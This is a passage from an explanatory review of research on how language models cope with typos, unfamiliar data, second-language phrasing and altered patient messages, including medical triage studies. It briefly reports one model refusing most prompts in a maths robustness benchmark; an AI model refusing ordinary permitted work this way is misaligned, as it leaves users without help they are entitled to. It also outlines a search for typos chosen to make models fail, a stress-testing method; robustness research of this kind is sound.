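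The argument has two weak points. A dataset released in 2022 can contain older text, and some of its reviews could have been on Flipkart's website for years. New text can also closely resemble old text. People complained about late deliveries in much the same words in 2020 and 2022, and the symptoms of pneumonia didn't change in between. The researchers concede much of this later in the paper, saying that product reviews and medical diagnosis are common subjects on the internet and that the two datasets might not be out-of-distribution for ChatGPT at all.

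*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) also selects reviews by length, and assumes without argument that its two OOD benchmarks are out-of-distribution for the models it tests.

### Unfamiliar or just difficult

Even if both sets were truly OOD, the scores would not show what the unfamiliarity cost. A theorem that Wang and colleagues quote in their appendix helps to explain why. In simplified form, it is

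ε(new) ≤ ε(familiar) + d + λ + c

Here ε(new) is a model's error rate on the new kind of data, ε(familiar) is its error rate on the kind it was trained on, and d is the distance between the two kinds. λ is the lowest combined error that any single model could achieve on both, and c shrinks as the training sample grows. The theorem gives an upper limit on error for two-label tasks, so it can't be used to divide ChatGPT's errors into exact parts, but it does show where errors can come from. A model may be bad at the task on any data, the new data may be different, or the task may be impossible to do well, for instance because the labels are wrong. The study measured only ε(new), not d, which is the only term that concerns unfamiliarity.

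Testing ChatGPT on Flipkart reviews from before 2021 as well would have helped show whether the newer reviews were harder for it. If it had also scored about 60 on the older reviews, the later date would not have lowered its score. The researchers list a comparison with pre-2021 data as future work.

Systems trained on DDXPlus score 97% to 99%, so the symptoms usually identify the disease. But the comparison with ChatGPT is only partial, because those systems had learned the patterns the computer used to generate its patients. ChatGPT may have scored low because these patterns were unfamiliar, because it was poor at diagnosis in general, or because the instruction was odd.

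Nor is either score a measure of consistency, because the researchers did not ask ChatGPT about a second version of any review or patient.

### Benchmarks with a matched score

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that shares several authors with the ChatGPT study, pairs each of eight GLUE tasks with data from other sources. For example, a model trained on film reviews is tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. ELECTRA-large, the best of the models trained this way, averaged 89.2 on the familiar data and 74.6 on the new data.

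People also did worse on the new data, averaging 80.1 compared with 87.1 on the old. Their 7-point drop suggests that some of the new sets are harder, and that part of any model's drop is unrelated to its training.

Yang and colleagues also tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a close relative of the ChatGPT of early 2023, after showing it one worked example per label. Its average score fell from 78.4 on familiar data to 66.9 on new data, but its sentiment score barely changed, at 95.8 on the film reviews and 95.9 on the new sets, which include Flipkart. The 95.9 combines four sources and uses only positive and negative labels, so it isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's 60.6. Still, it suggests that the neutral label, the doubtful labels and the scoring lowered the 2023 result more than any unfamiliarity in the Flipkart reviews did.

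The comparison makes less sense for a chatbot than for a model trained on one dataset. *GLUE-X* uses two sets of paraphrase questions, MRPC and QQP, as each other's OOD data. QQP is new to a model trained only on MRPC. But for gpt-3.5-turbo, a QQP question counts as familiar or OOD depending on which dataset the few worked examples in the prompt came from. Yang and colleagues warn that the model may have seen all of these datasets in training.

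Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that earlier benchmarks used OOD data chosen for its popularity. For example, researchers often train on film reviews from SST and test on very similar film reviews from IMDb. For their own benchmark, BOSS, Yuan and colleagues first picked a large and varied training set for each of five tasks. They then discarded the candidate test sets closest in meaning to the training set. Among the rest, they favoured the sets on which the trained model lost the most accuracy. The table shows the results for sentiment.

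| Data | T5-large, trained on Amazon reviews | gpt-3.5-turbo, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews (familiar) | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| DynaSent, sentences meant to mislead models | 47.4 | 74.5 |
| SemEval, tweets | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| SST, film reviews | 75.2 | 77.0 |

The chatbot model, gpt-3.5-turbo, appears far more robust, losing 11 points on DynaSent where T5-large loses 44. But Yuan and colleagues included these sets partly because T5-large did badly on them, which exaggerates its losses just as a search for harmful typos does. Amazon reviews also count as "familiar" only for T5-large. In spotting toxic comments, another of the tasks, the chatbot scored higher on one of the supposedly unfamiliar sets (80.6) than on the familiar one (76.1).

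Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which datasets are out of distribution for large language models. They say the only confirmed shift is the one over time, which requires data released after a model's training data ends.

### Shakespearean film reviews and later news

A different team, Wang and colleagues, tested changes of both style and date in *DecodingTrust*. For the style test, they rewrote film-review sentences from SST-2 in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible and poetry. According to *aiXamine* (2025), which reuses the 9,592 rewritten sentences, some changes replace single words, such as "do" with "doth", and others paraphrase the whole sentence.

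With this design, accuracy on each style can be compared directly with accuracy on the original sentences. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 88.7% on the original sentences, 81.0% on tweets, 69.3% on poetry, 64.6% on Shakespeare and 63.1% on the Bible. GPT-4's accuracy fell less, from 94.4% on the original sentences to 90.6% on tweets, 85.8% on poetry and 83.1% on both Shakespeare and the Bible. Eight worked examples in Shakespearean style raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on that style to 74.2%, while eight in ordinary English raised it to 67.7%.

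The styles are unusual for film reviews, but Shakespeare and the Bible are common online, so they are not very unfamiliar to a model trained on internet text. Paraphrasing can also blur the opinion in a sentence so that the original label no longer fits. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore be due to the rewriting rather than the models.

The team also asked multiple-choice news questions about events after the models' training data ended, and compared the results with those for 2020 events. A model should decline to answer questions about the later events because its training data doesn't cover them. The team reported how often each model declined and how accurate it was when it answered. GPT-4 declined more often than GPT-3.5 and was more accurate when it answered, but it still made up answers about later events. Adding "I don't know" to the options made GPT-4 decline more often and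 improved its accuracy on the questions it answered, but did not help GPT-3.5.

Worked examples could undo this caution. On the 2020 questions, GPT-3.5 declined to answer 15.9% of the time without examples and 1.3% after five examples from the same quiz. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 73.5% to 72.1%, so it mostly gave wrong answers where it had previously declined.

News questions have the strongest case for being OOD of anything in these tests. But the team notes that later GPT versions may include the events in their training data, in which case the questions would no longer be OOD.

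### Models whose training data is known

By 2026, researchers had two better ways to show that data is OOD, though neither works fully on a commercial chatbot. One is to search the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, measures how much its OOD images overlap in meaning with the open training data of such models. It estimates with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of open models. For closed models, whose training data can't be searched, the paper can only use this result as a premise in an indirect argument.

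Little overlap in subject matter with the training data may not be enough to make a test unfamiliar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution for language models. It warns that a model can look robust on a benchmark that resembles its training data but fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes. On that view, an instruction to diagnose a patient in one word may be more unfamiliar than the details of the patient's case.

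The other way is to build a model with known gaps in its training data. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos, so typos are OOD for this model. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo doesn't change how the text splits into tokens. The team then trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to represent the model's internal values with a few active features out of 4,096. The number of different features in use rose almost steadily with the share of misspelt words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo.

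The team then added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The last model's written reasoning usually suggested that it had detected the typo. These are large losses for so few typos, but oddly, raising the share to 75% lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by only another 6 points. Something besides the typos may have differed between the clean and altered runs.

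Suresh and colleagues also call these typos OOD, but the web is full of misspellings, and commercial models were certainly trained on many of them. In Llama, whose internal values are public, the typos again activated more features. The team could not check this in the two OpenAI models because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to those values.

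## Keyboard typos in many languages, and in second-language English

Most typo tests are in English, and many change letters without regard to where the keys are. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates typing slips on the keyboards of 12 languages. Zhao and colleagues used it to test 18 open models, and scores fell on all five kinds of task as typos increased. The paper appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

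### How MulTypo makes a typo

The user chooses a typo rate, and MulTypo multiplies it by the number of words in the text and rounds the result to get the number of typos. A rate of 10% means one typo for every ten words. MulTypo adds the typos one at a time, each time picking a word, a position in the word and one of four kinds of typo.

| Typo | What happens | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A neighbouring letter takes the place of the right one | 28.25% |
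| Deletion | A letter goes missing | 28.25% |
| Transposition | Two adjacent letters change places | 28.25% |
| Insertion | An extra letter from a neighbouring key appears | 15.25% |

A letter's neighbours are the keys directly to its left and right. Transpositions usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other, so MulTypo only swaps letters that a ten-finger typist types with different hands.

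At a rate of 10%, MulTypo makes one typo in the ten-word sentence "Each passenger must show three documents when they land here". It can't pick the word "three", because changing a number could change the right answer. Every other word gets a weight equal to the square root of its length, because typos are more common in longer words. The seven four-letter words weigh 2 each and the two nine-letter words weigh 3 each, for a total of 20. "Documents" therefore has a 15% chance of being picked and "they" has a 10% chance.

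Suppose the program picks the word "documents". It never changes the first letter, and the chance of picking each later letter rises steadily from 8% for the "o" to 17% for the final "s". If it replaces the "u", the result on an English keyboard is "docyments" or "dociments". A German keyboard has a "z" where the English one has a "y", so "docyments" would become "doczments". Deleting the "u" gives "docments". The program can't swap the "u" with the "m" because the right hand types both.

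At a rate of 40%, three more typos follow. The weight of "documents" falls from 3 to 1.5, which helps spread the typos out. The result might be "Each passemger must show three docyments when tehy lnd here".

To check that the typos look real, Zhao and colleagues showed at least 15 people per language 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a program that ignores keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic. But in Arabic and Tamil, people found fewer than half of MulTypo's sentences natural.

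### Which tasks suffered

The 18 models come from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families and have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, which is small for a chatbot. The team put typos in the questions, passages and answer options at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, but not in the instructions. At 10%, the largest Gemma model lost 3.7% of its average score and the smallest lost 9.9%. OLMo showed a similar pattern, but Qwen's small and large models each lost 5.7% and its middle one lost 8.2%.

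Language inference, where a model decides whether one statement follows from another, seemed least affected by typos. Qwen's scores on it barely changed at a 10% typo rate, but its scores on school maths problems fell from about 40 with no typos to about 27 at the highest rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gist of a misspelt sentence is often enough to classify it, while typos more easily disrupt a solution with several steps.

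That is plausible, but correct guesses also raise the inference scores. The team published exact scores for one model, Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. The last column shows how much of its lead over guessing the model lost when the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%.

| Task | Guessing | 10% typos | 70% typos | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 33.3 | 55.8 | 43.2 | 56% |
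| Reading comprehension | 25.0 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 29% |
| General knowledge | 25.0 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 66% |
| School maths | 0 | 53.8 | 38.8 | 28% |

By this measure, typos harmed inference more than maths. Inference only looks robust because the model's score was not very far above guessing to begin with, so it had little room to fall. This may also explain why, in *LANTERN* (2026), typos steadily lowered small models' scores on MMLU but had no clear effect on GPQA, a set of much harder science questions.

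The maths losses may also be somewhat inflated because the team cut off answers at 200 tokens. A model that used extra words to deal with a typo could reach the limit before giving its answer.

### Training, examples and language

Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean questions but did not make the models more robust to typos. The tuned models often lost at least as many points as the untuned ones, partly because their scores started higher. On the maths problems, the scores of Gemma's tuned models fell from about 48 to 33 at a typo rate of 40%.

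Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help either. Gemma and Qwen scored higher with three examples than with none, but the gap between clean and misspelt questions hardly changed, although the examples also contained typos, with the right answers left intact. In *PromptRobust*, three examples did reduce the loss, but those attacks damaged the instruction, and a model can work out the task from examples. It can't work out from them what a misspelt word in a new question was supposed to be.

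The losses also differed between languages. At 10%, Gemma lost 1.5% in German and 2.8% in French, but between 9.4% and 11.9% in Hindi, Arabic, Bengali and Russian. Its English score rose by 2.0%. Typos are unlikely to help, so the rise gives some idea of how much chance affects these figures.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models cope best with typos in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin alphabet, but some results don't fit this pattern. Qwen's performance fell more in English (5.6%) than in Russian (4.7%), and Gemma's didn't fall in Greek. The averages also cover different tasks for different languages, and the Greek one includes no maths.

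MulTypo doesn't cover Japanese or Chinese, whose writers usually type sounds that software converts into characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated this process for Japanese. Typing "sanka" can produce the word for "participation", but the slip "sanak" produces a meaningless string. Such slips consistently lowered the accuracy of 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters. Choosing another word that sounds the same, such as "oxidation" (also "sanka"), did much less harm.

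### Second-language English with typos

*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested second-language English and typos separately and together. The program Trans-EnV rewrote English questions as beginners with eight different first languages might phrase them, with errors such as missing articles or verbs that don't agree with their subjects. MulTypo then added typos. Each question appeared in four conditions: standard English, second-language English, standard English with typos, and second-language English with typos.

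The researchers then compared the combined loss with the two separate ones:

interaction = (loss from phrasing + loss from typos) − combined loss

If the interaction is zero, the losses add up. If it is positive, they are *subadditive*, meaning the combined loss is smaller than the sum, though it can still be larger than either loss alone. If it is negative, they are *superadditive*, meaning the combined loss is larger than the sum. The table shows the accuracy drops on MMLU, in percentage points, at a typo rate of 70%.

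| Model | Clean accuracy | Phrasing | Typos | Sum | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 12.8 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.2 | 20.6 | 19.1 | 39.7 | 26.9 |

LLaMA is the clearest subadditive case. Its combined loss of 26.9 points is larger than either separate loss but almost 13 points short of their sum. Some shortfall is expected, because a typo can't lower the score on a question the model already gets wrong due to the phrasing. Phrasing alone left LLaMA with 70% of its clean score, and typos alone left 72%. If the two effects were independent, LLaMA would keep about 51% of its clean score, a loss of 34 points.

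There is some reason to doubt LLaMA's clean score. It is identical to Qwen's, and a 10% typo rate lowered LLaMA's score by 10.5 points in standard English but lowered the other three models' scores by at most 2.0 points. If the clean score is too high, the interaction is too high by the same amount. For the other models, the combined loss is within 2 points of the sum of the separate losses. Liu and colleagues report an interaction of 10.8 points for ChatGPT-5.2, but their printed accuracies give about 0.5 points at this typo rate.

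On GSM8K's maths problems, the combined loss equalled the sum of the separate losses on average. Results were mixed on tasks with free-form answers. In MT-Bench, where another model grades conversations, the combined loss was larger than that sum for ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, and smaller for Qwen.

Beginner's phrasing lowered ChatGPT-5.2's MMLU score about three times as much as even the heaviest typos did, and a typo rate of 10% lowered it by only 0.8 points. Some of the loss from phrasing may come from the program that rewrote the questions, since a law question in very simple English may no longer contain the detail that decides the answer. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions, typos did more harm than phrasing. ChatGPT-5.2 fell from 78.4% to 64.3% with beginner's phrasing and to 52.9% with the heaviest typos. Automatic checks may exaggerate the loss from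 typos, because a model that copies a required keyword with its typo would fail them.

### Errors in a translation request

Someone who asks for a translation can also make mistakes in the request itself. In *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) added seven kinds of error to four standard requests, leaving the text to be translated and the names of the languages intact. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three language pairs.

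Spelling errors lowered the scores more consistently than simplified phrasing did. The correlation between translation quality and closeness to the original request was highest for letters changed completely at random (0.77), compared with 0.49 for realistic misspellings and 0.18 for simplified phrases. These correlations measure how consistently quality fell, not how much. The choice among the four requests made more difference than most realistic errors, and with one of them simplified phrasing even seemed to help.

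Many of the lower scores arose because the models added remarks such as "here is your translation" or repeated the source sentence, which automatic scoring penalises, and not because the translations were worse. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, as its lower scores more often reflected a worse translation. Some models still translated when people could not read the request, probably because the language names and the text were enough to show what the user wanted.

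### Random typos and searched typos

Belinkov and Bisk reported in 2017 that typos ruin machine translation. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, ran similar tests on newer systems, with random typos in 10% to 100% of the words. They scored the results with COMET, a trained model that compares the translation with a human one. They used the scores to estimate how many points a system would lose if every word had a typo.

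With swapped letters in English-to-German translation, a small conventional system would lose 73.6 points from its score of 84.6 on clean text, while GPT-3.5 would lose only 3.9 from 88.5. GPT-3.5's loss was larger from Korean to English, at 20.9 points. GPT-3.5 is an old model now, so this resilience is not new.

A typo also does less damage in translation than in maths, because a misread word spoils only part of a translation but can make the whole answer to a maths problem wrong. This may be why the same kind of typo looks harmless in one study and serious in another.

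The other big difference is whether anyone looked for harmful typos. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that finds the words with the most influence on a model's output, tries a batch of typos in those words, and keeps the typo that makes the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question" most likely. It repeats this for each additional typo. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K, MMLU and BBH (a set of reasoning puzzles).

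| Model | Clean | Four random typos | Four searched typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 47.5 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8 | 49.2 | 40.1 |

In the Vicuna row, four random typos make almost no difference, but four typos chosen by a search reduce the model's correct answers by a fifth. Random typos show the average effect, while a search is meant to find rare bad cases. If only 1% of the possible sets of typos cause a wrong answer to a question, a program that tries 100 sets at random has a 63% chance of finding one. The result for random typos is more useful to somebody who types carelessly, and the search result to somebody worried about sabotage.

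The program had found the typos by testing Mistral-7B, so the Vicuna result also shows that typos chosen to lower one model's accuracy can lower another's. GPT-4 was less affected by the same typos. Eight of them lowered its accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions from 88% to 81%, and its average losses across the three sets were 2.3 to 3.5 points. Gan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's human-level comprehension. But they never searched for typos using GPT-4, so typos chosen for it could lower its accuracy considerably more.

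### Typos and the newest models

GPT-5.4 is the newest model in these typo tests. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave it 100 questions from each of four sets, with typos in 10% of the words. They ran it with reasoning effort (how much step-by-step text it writes before answering) switched off and then set to high.

| GPT-5.4 | Clean | Wrong neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
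|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| High reasoning effort | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

These are large losses for a leading model, and reasoning seems to have made them worse. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that an early misreading carries further through a longer chain of reasoning. But the test had only 400 questions, so the 5.7-point gap between the two settings under wrong-key typos is about as large as the margin of error.

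Some of the loss comes from typos that change the question. Unlike MulTypo, this team's program can alter numbers. Swapping the digits of 48, for example, gives 84, so the original answer is no longer right. In four smaller models, swaps turned 77% of correct GSM8K answers wrong when they affected a number, and 33% when they did not. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 lost 23 points on GSM8K when one word in ten contained a swap. Liu and colleagues left numbers unchanged, and the strongest models in their test lost only 5 to 7 points on GSM8K at a typo rate of 70%.

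Typos in numbers can't explain all of the losses, because GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort also lost 23 points to wrong-key typos on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. All four models in Liu and colleagues' study, including ChatGPT-5.2, lost only about 3 points to typos on that set. The two results are hard to reconcile, and a rerun with more questions and no typos in the numbers would help show which is closer to the truth.

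Results from other tests of recent models are just as mixed. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and similar changes to words lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by several points. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which rearranges the text of maths problems instead of misspelling it, GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, largely because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols.

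## Patient messages with typos, gaps and changes of tone

If a chatbot changes its answer about whether a patient should see a doctor, someone who needs treatment may be told to stay home. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers questions about breathing problems, points out that a medically correct explanation can still be unsafe if it recommends seeking care at the wrong time. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect treatment, and the models' advice changed, often towards recommending less care.

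### Nine versions of a message

The team used 147 posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions, and 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a medical summary written by GPT-4. It left out cases such as ovarian cancer, where gender obviously matters.

One cancer patient reports a rash on the arms and legs "over the past few days" and asks if it is a side effect. With typos, the phrase becomes "over the pastV feWw days". A program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, or about one typo in every six words. The letters were random, so these typos look less human than MulTypo's. Other versions of the message had extra spaces and line breaks, only capitals, only lower case, or exclamation marks instead of full stops.

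Llama-3-8B, a small open model, wrote the other four versions. Two of them swapped or removed the patient's gender. The "uncertain" version begins "I think I've developed a rash", and the "colourful" one begins "Oh god, I've developed a rash".

GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med each wrote three free-text replies to every version. Llama-3-8B then labelled each reply by whether it advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test, referral or other medical resource.

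### How often the advice changed

Gourabathina and colleagues also reran the original messages and subtracted the changes that occurred even then. The table shows the remaining increases in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Alteration | Any change in advice on home care | Switched to home care | Wrongly switched to home care | No longer told to see a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
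| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Uncertain | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Colourful | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 |

The standard in the third column is doctors' answers, which the team had for 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the Reddit posts. Overall accuracy did not change, so a test that measured only changes in accuracy would not have detected the problem.

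Typos changed the advice on home care about as often as most other alterations, but the increase in switches to home care was too small to distinguish from chance. If the first two columns are shares of the same messages, most of the extra changes caused by typos were towards more care, while nearly all of those caused by lower case were towards less.

With most alterations, the models changed their advice on seeing a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly stopped recommending a visit. With extra white space, they made about 7% more errors for women than for men. But the men and women had different complaints, which may explain part of the gap.

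The team found similar gaps when it had each model guess the patient's gender from messages without gender markers, then compared the two guessed groups. The best model was right only 55% of the time, so these groups have little to do with actual gender. They may differ in how serious the cases were. GPT-4, for example, did not suggest urgent action for any cancer patient it had labelled female.

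In a separate test, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases written by clinicians, either from the full description or after a simulated conversation with the patient. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, lower case by about as much, and even exclamation marks by 5 to 8 points. These similar drops are odd given how different the changes were, and something else may have differed between the original and altered runs.

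### Which alterations should leave the advice alone

These results count as failures only if the right advice stayed the same. Spaces, capitals and exclamation marks hardly ever carry medical information. Typos don't remove any unless they make a word, such as a drug's name, unreadable.

Whether a patient's gender should affect the answer is less clear, even without cases such as ovarian cancer. In one Reddit post that the team kept, a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need medicine to prevent strokes. Doctors have long estimated stroke risk with a score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which adds a point for being female, so a doctor could reasonably give a man different advice.

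Changes of tone are the most doubtful test of consistency because they can change what a message means. A patient who only thinks there is a rash has given weaker evidence of one, and a doctor might want to look at it. The instruction for colourful language was to use words such as "really" and "very", which can make a symptom sound worse. The rash patient's question became "Is this really a side effect", as if the patient doubted an earlier explanation.

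The colourful version had the largest effect in the table, but that effect is also one of the hardest to call an error. The white space and lower case versions are better evidence of a fault, because they added nothing a doctor could use and still moved advice towards less care.

### Clinicians reading the same messages

Clinicians' answers to the altered messages are a more direct test. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared how 36 medical students and four models responded when the patient's gender or the message's tone changed. Three students read each version, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The researchers concluded that the students were more consistent than the models.

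The measure they used makes this conclusion doubtful. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing the answer to the original message helps predict the answer to the altered one. A model that answers "no" every time is perfectly consistent, yet it scores zero because its answers never vary. The models almost never recommended home care, so their scores on that question had to be low. The students also agreed only modestly with one another, scoring 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

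In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten physicians, with an average of 12 years of experience, instead of students. Three physicians read each version, and the researchers treated the majority view on the original message as the right answer. The table shows how often the majority changed when other physicians read the altered message. These rates are calculated from the number of cases the researchers kept for a later analysis.

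| Alteration | Home care | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 23% | 10% | 11% |
| Gender removed | 23% | 10% | 11% |
| Uncertain | 23% | 9% | 13% |
| Colourful | 26% | 12% | 14% |

Some of these changes come from ordinary disagreement between doctors. No second group read the original messages, so we can't tell how many. But hesitant wording changed the majority answer about as often as swapping the patient's gender did, which suggests that it had little effect of its own. Colourful wording changed the majority answer slightly more often on all three questions. The comparison is rough because the tone changes covered only the Reddit posts and cancer questions, on which the doctors agreed least.

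The researchers then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over the four alterations and three questions, accuracy fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. GPT-4o lost about 5 points with either change of tone, but only 1 to 2 with the changes of gender. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is weak evidence that they were consistent, because the researchers had removed the cases where the physicians' majority answer changed.

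These losses are the best evidence that models react to tone when doctors don't. But as the researchers acknowledge, they don't prove that the messages were medically equivalent, because a doctor can become more worried without changing a yes-or-no answer.

The errors also went in the opposite direction from those in the first study. Most of the models in *Sense and Sensitivity* recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altering the messages often made this worse. These models were newer than the first study's, and they answered the three questions directly instead of writing a reply for another model to interpret. Either difference could explain the reversal, so altered messages may not generally lead to less care.

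### Misspelt words and missing words

A missing word may be harder to interpret than a misspelt one, which usually gives the reader some clue to what was meant. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. They cite an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain typos, and note that patients may also leave things out because they are ill, tired or protecting their privacy.

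Their dataset covers three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, and answering questions about medical notes. None of them involves advising a patient. The team tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical model that labels text, on 1,000 examples per task. They left BlueBERT out of the question-answering task.

A program misspelt words, deleted them or replaced them with words that sound alike, such as "decease" for "disease". It altered only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. One question was about how a drug affected a patient's "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes. In the version with deletions, only "scleral" was left of that term.

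The team tested typos and deletions in 10%, 30% and 50% of the words, and sound-alikes in 10%, 20% and 30%. The table tallies the results across all tasks, models and rates. A score that fell by less than 5% of its original value counts as stable, and one that fell by more than half counts as a collapse.

| Alteration | Better | Stable | Worse | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
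| Sound-alikes | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deletions | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The paper's abstract reports that performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases. That total includes several scores, such as accuracy and F1, for the same set of answers. The table includes each set only once, and the share is almost the same, at 40 of 72.

Deletions did the most harm, as one would expect. If half the words in a sentence are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, the 50% rate deletes all of them. No reader could answer reliably without those words, so a sharp drop in performance at that rate doesn't show that a model is fragile. The lowest rate is a fairer test, although even one missing word can be essential.

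Some of the improvements are doubtful too. One abstract about gallbladder cancer is labelled "digestive system disease". The model classified it as a tumour, which the benchmark counted as wrong. When the program altered key words such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model lost the most important fact in the text and chose the expected label, which raised its score.

A model's advice can also change too little when information is missing. *MedPerturb* had one AI play a doctor and another a patient, then turned the patient's answers into a summary. Any detail the "doctor" didn't ask about could disappear. *The Medium is the Message* gives an example of this method in which the summary of a skin complaint omits the patient's age, 20. The medical students recommended home care over 30% more often from such summaries than from the original cases, while the models' advice barely changed on average.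 The students may have been reacting to the missing details, or they may have found the AI-written text harder to interpret.

### Missing test results in 2026

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a newer system, OpenAI's health chatbot. In January 2026, when it ran on GPT-5-mini, they gave it the same cases with and without measurements, examination findings and laboratory results. The table shows its accuracy on cases with one correct level of urgency.

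| Correct advice | With results | Without results |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 65.6% | 4.7% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 86.2% | 67.5% |
| Go to the emergency department | 43.8% | 53.1% |

Without results, the chatbot told 95% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. This counts as an error in the test, but caution is reasonable when the reassuring results are missing. A doctor could have asked for more information, but the chatbot was instructed to choose an answer even if it would normally ask questions.

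More information did not always help in emergencies. One of the two emergency cases in the table was a patient with type 1 diabetes and a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot correctly chose the emergency department all 16 times without test results, but when given the results it recommended waiting up to 48 hours in 5 of 16 replies, some of which described the patient's normal potassium as reassuring.

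The researchers also varied the patient's race and gender and found no significant effect, though the test was too small to rule one out. In cases with two acceptable answers, a remark by family or friends playing down the symptoms raised the share of recommendations that shifted from 3.3% to 13.3%. Doctors might also give such a remark some weight, but the researchers did not test this.

Neither this study nor *Sense and Sensitivity* included typos. *The Medium is the Message* found that typos caused a 7-point change in advice, but it tested GPT-4 and other models of its time, so the result may not hold for the models patients use now.

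## Irrelevant facts in maths and logic problems

School maths problems usually contain only the facts needed to solve them, but everyday questions often include irrelevant ones. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests how one irrelevant fact affects a model's answer. Its benchmark, GSM-IC, adds such a fact to problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems.

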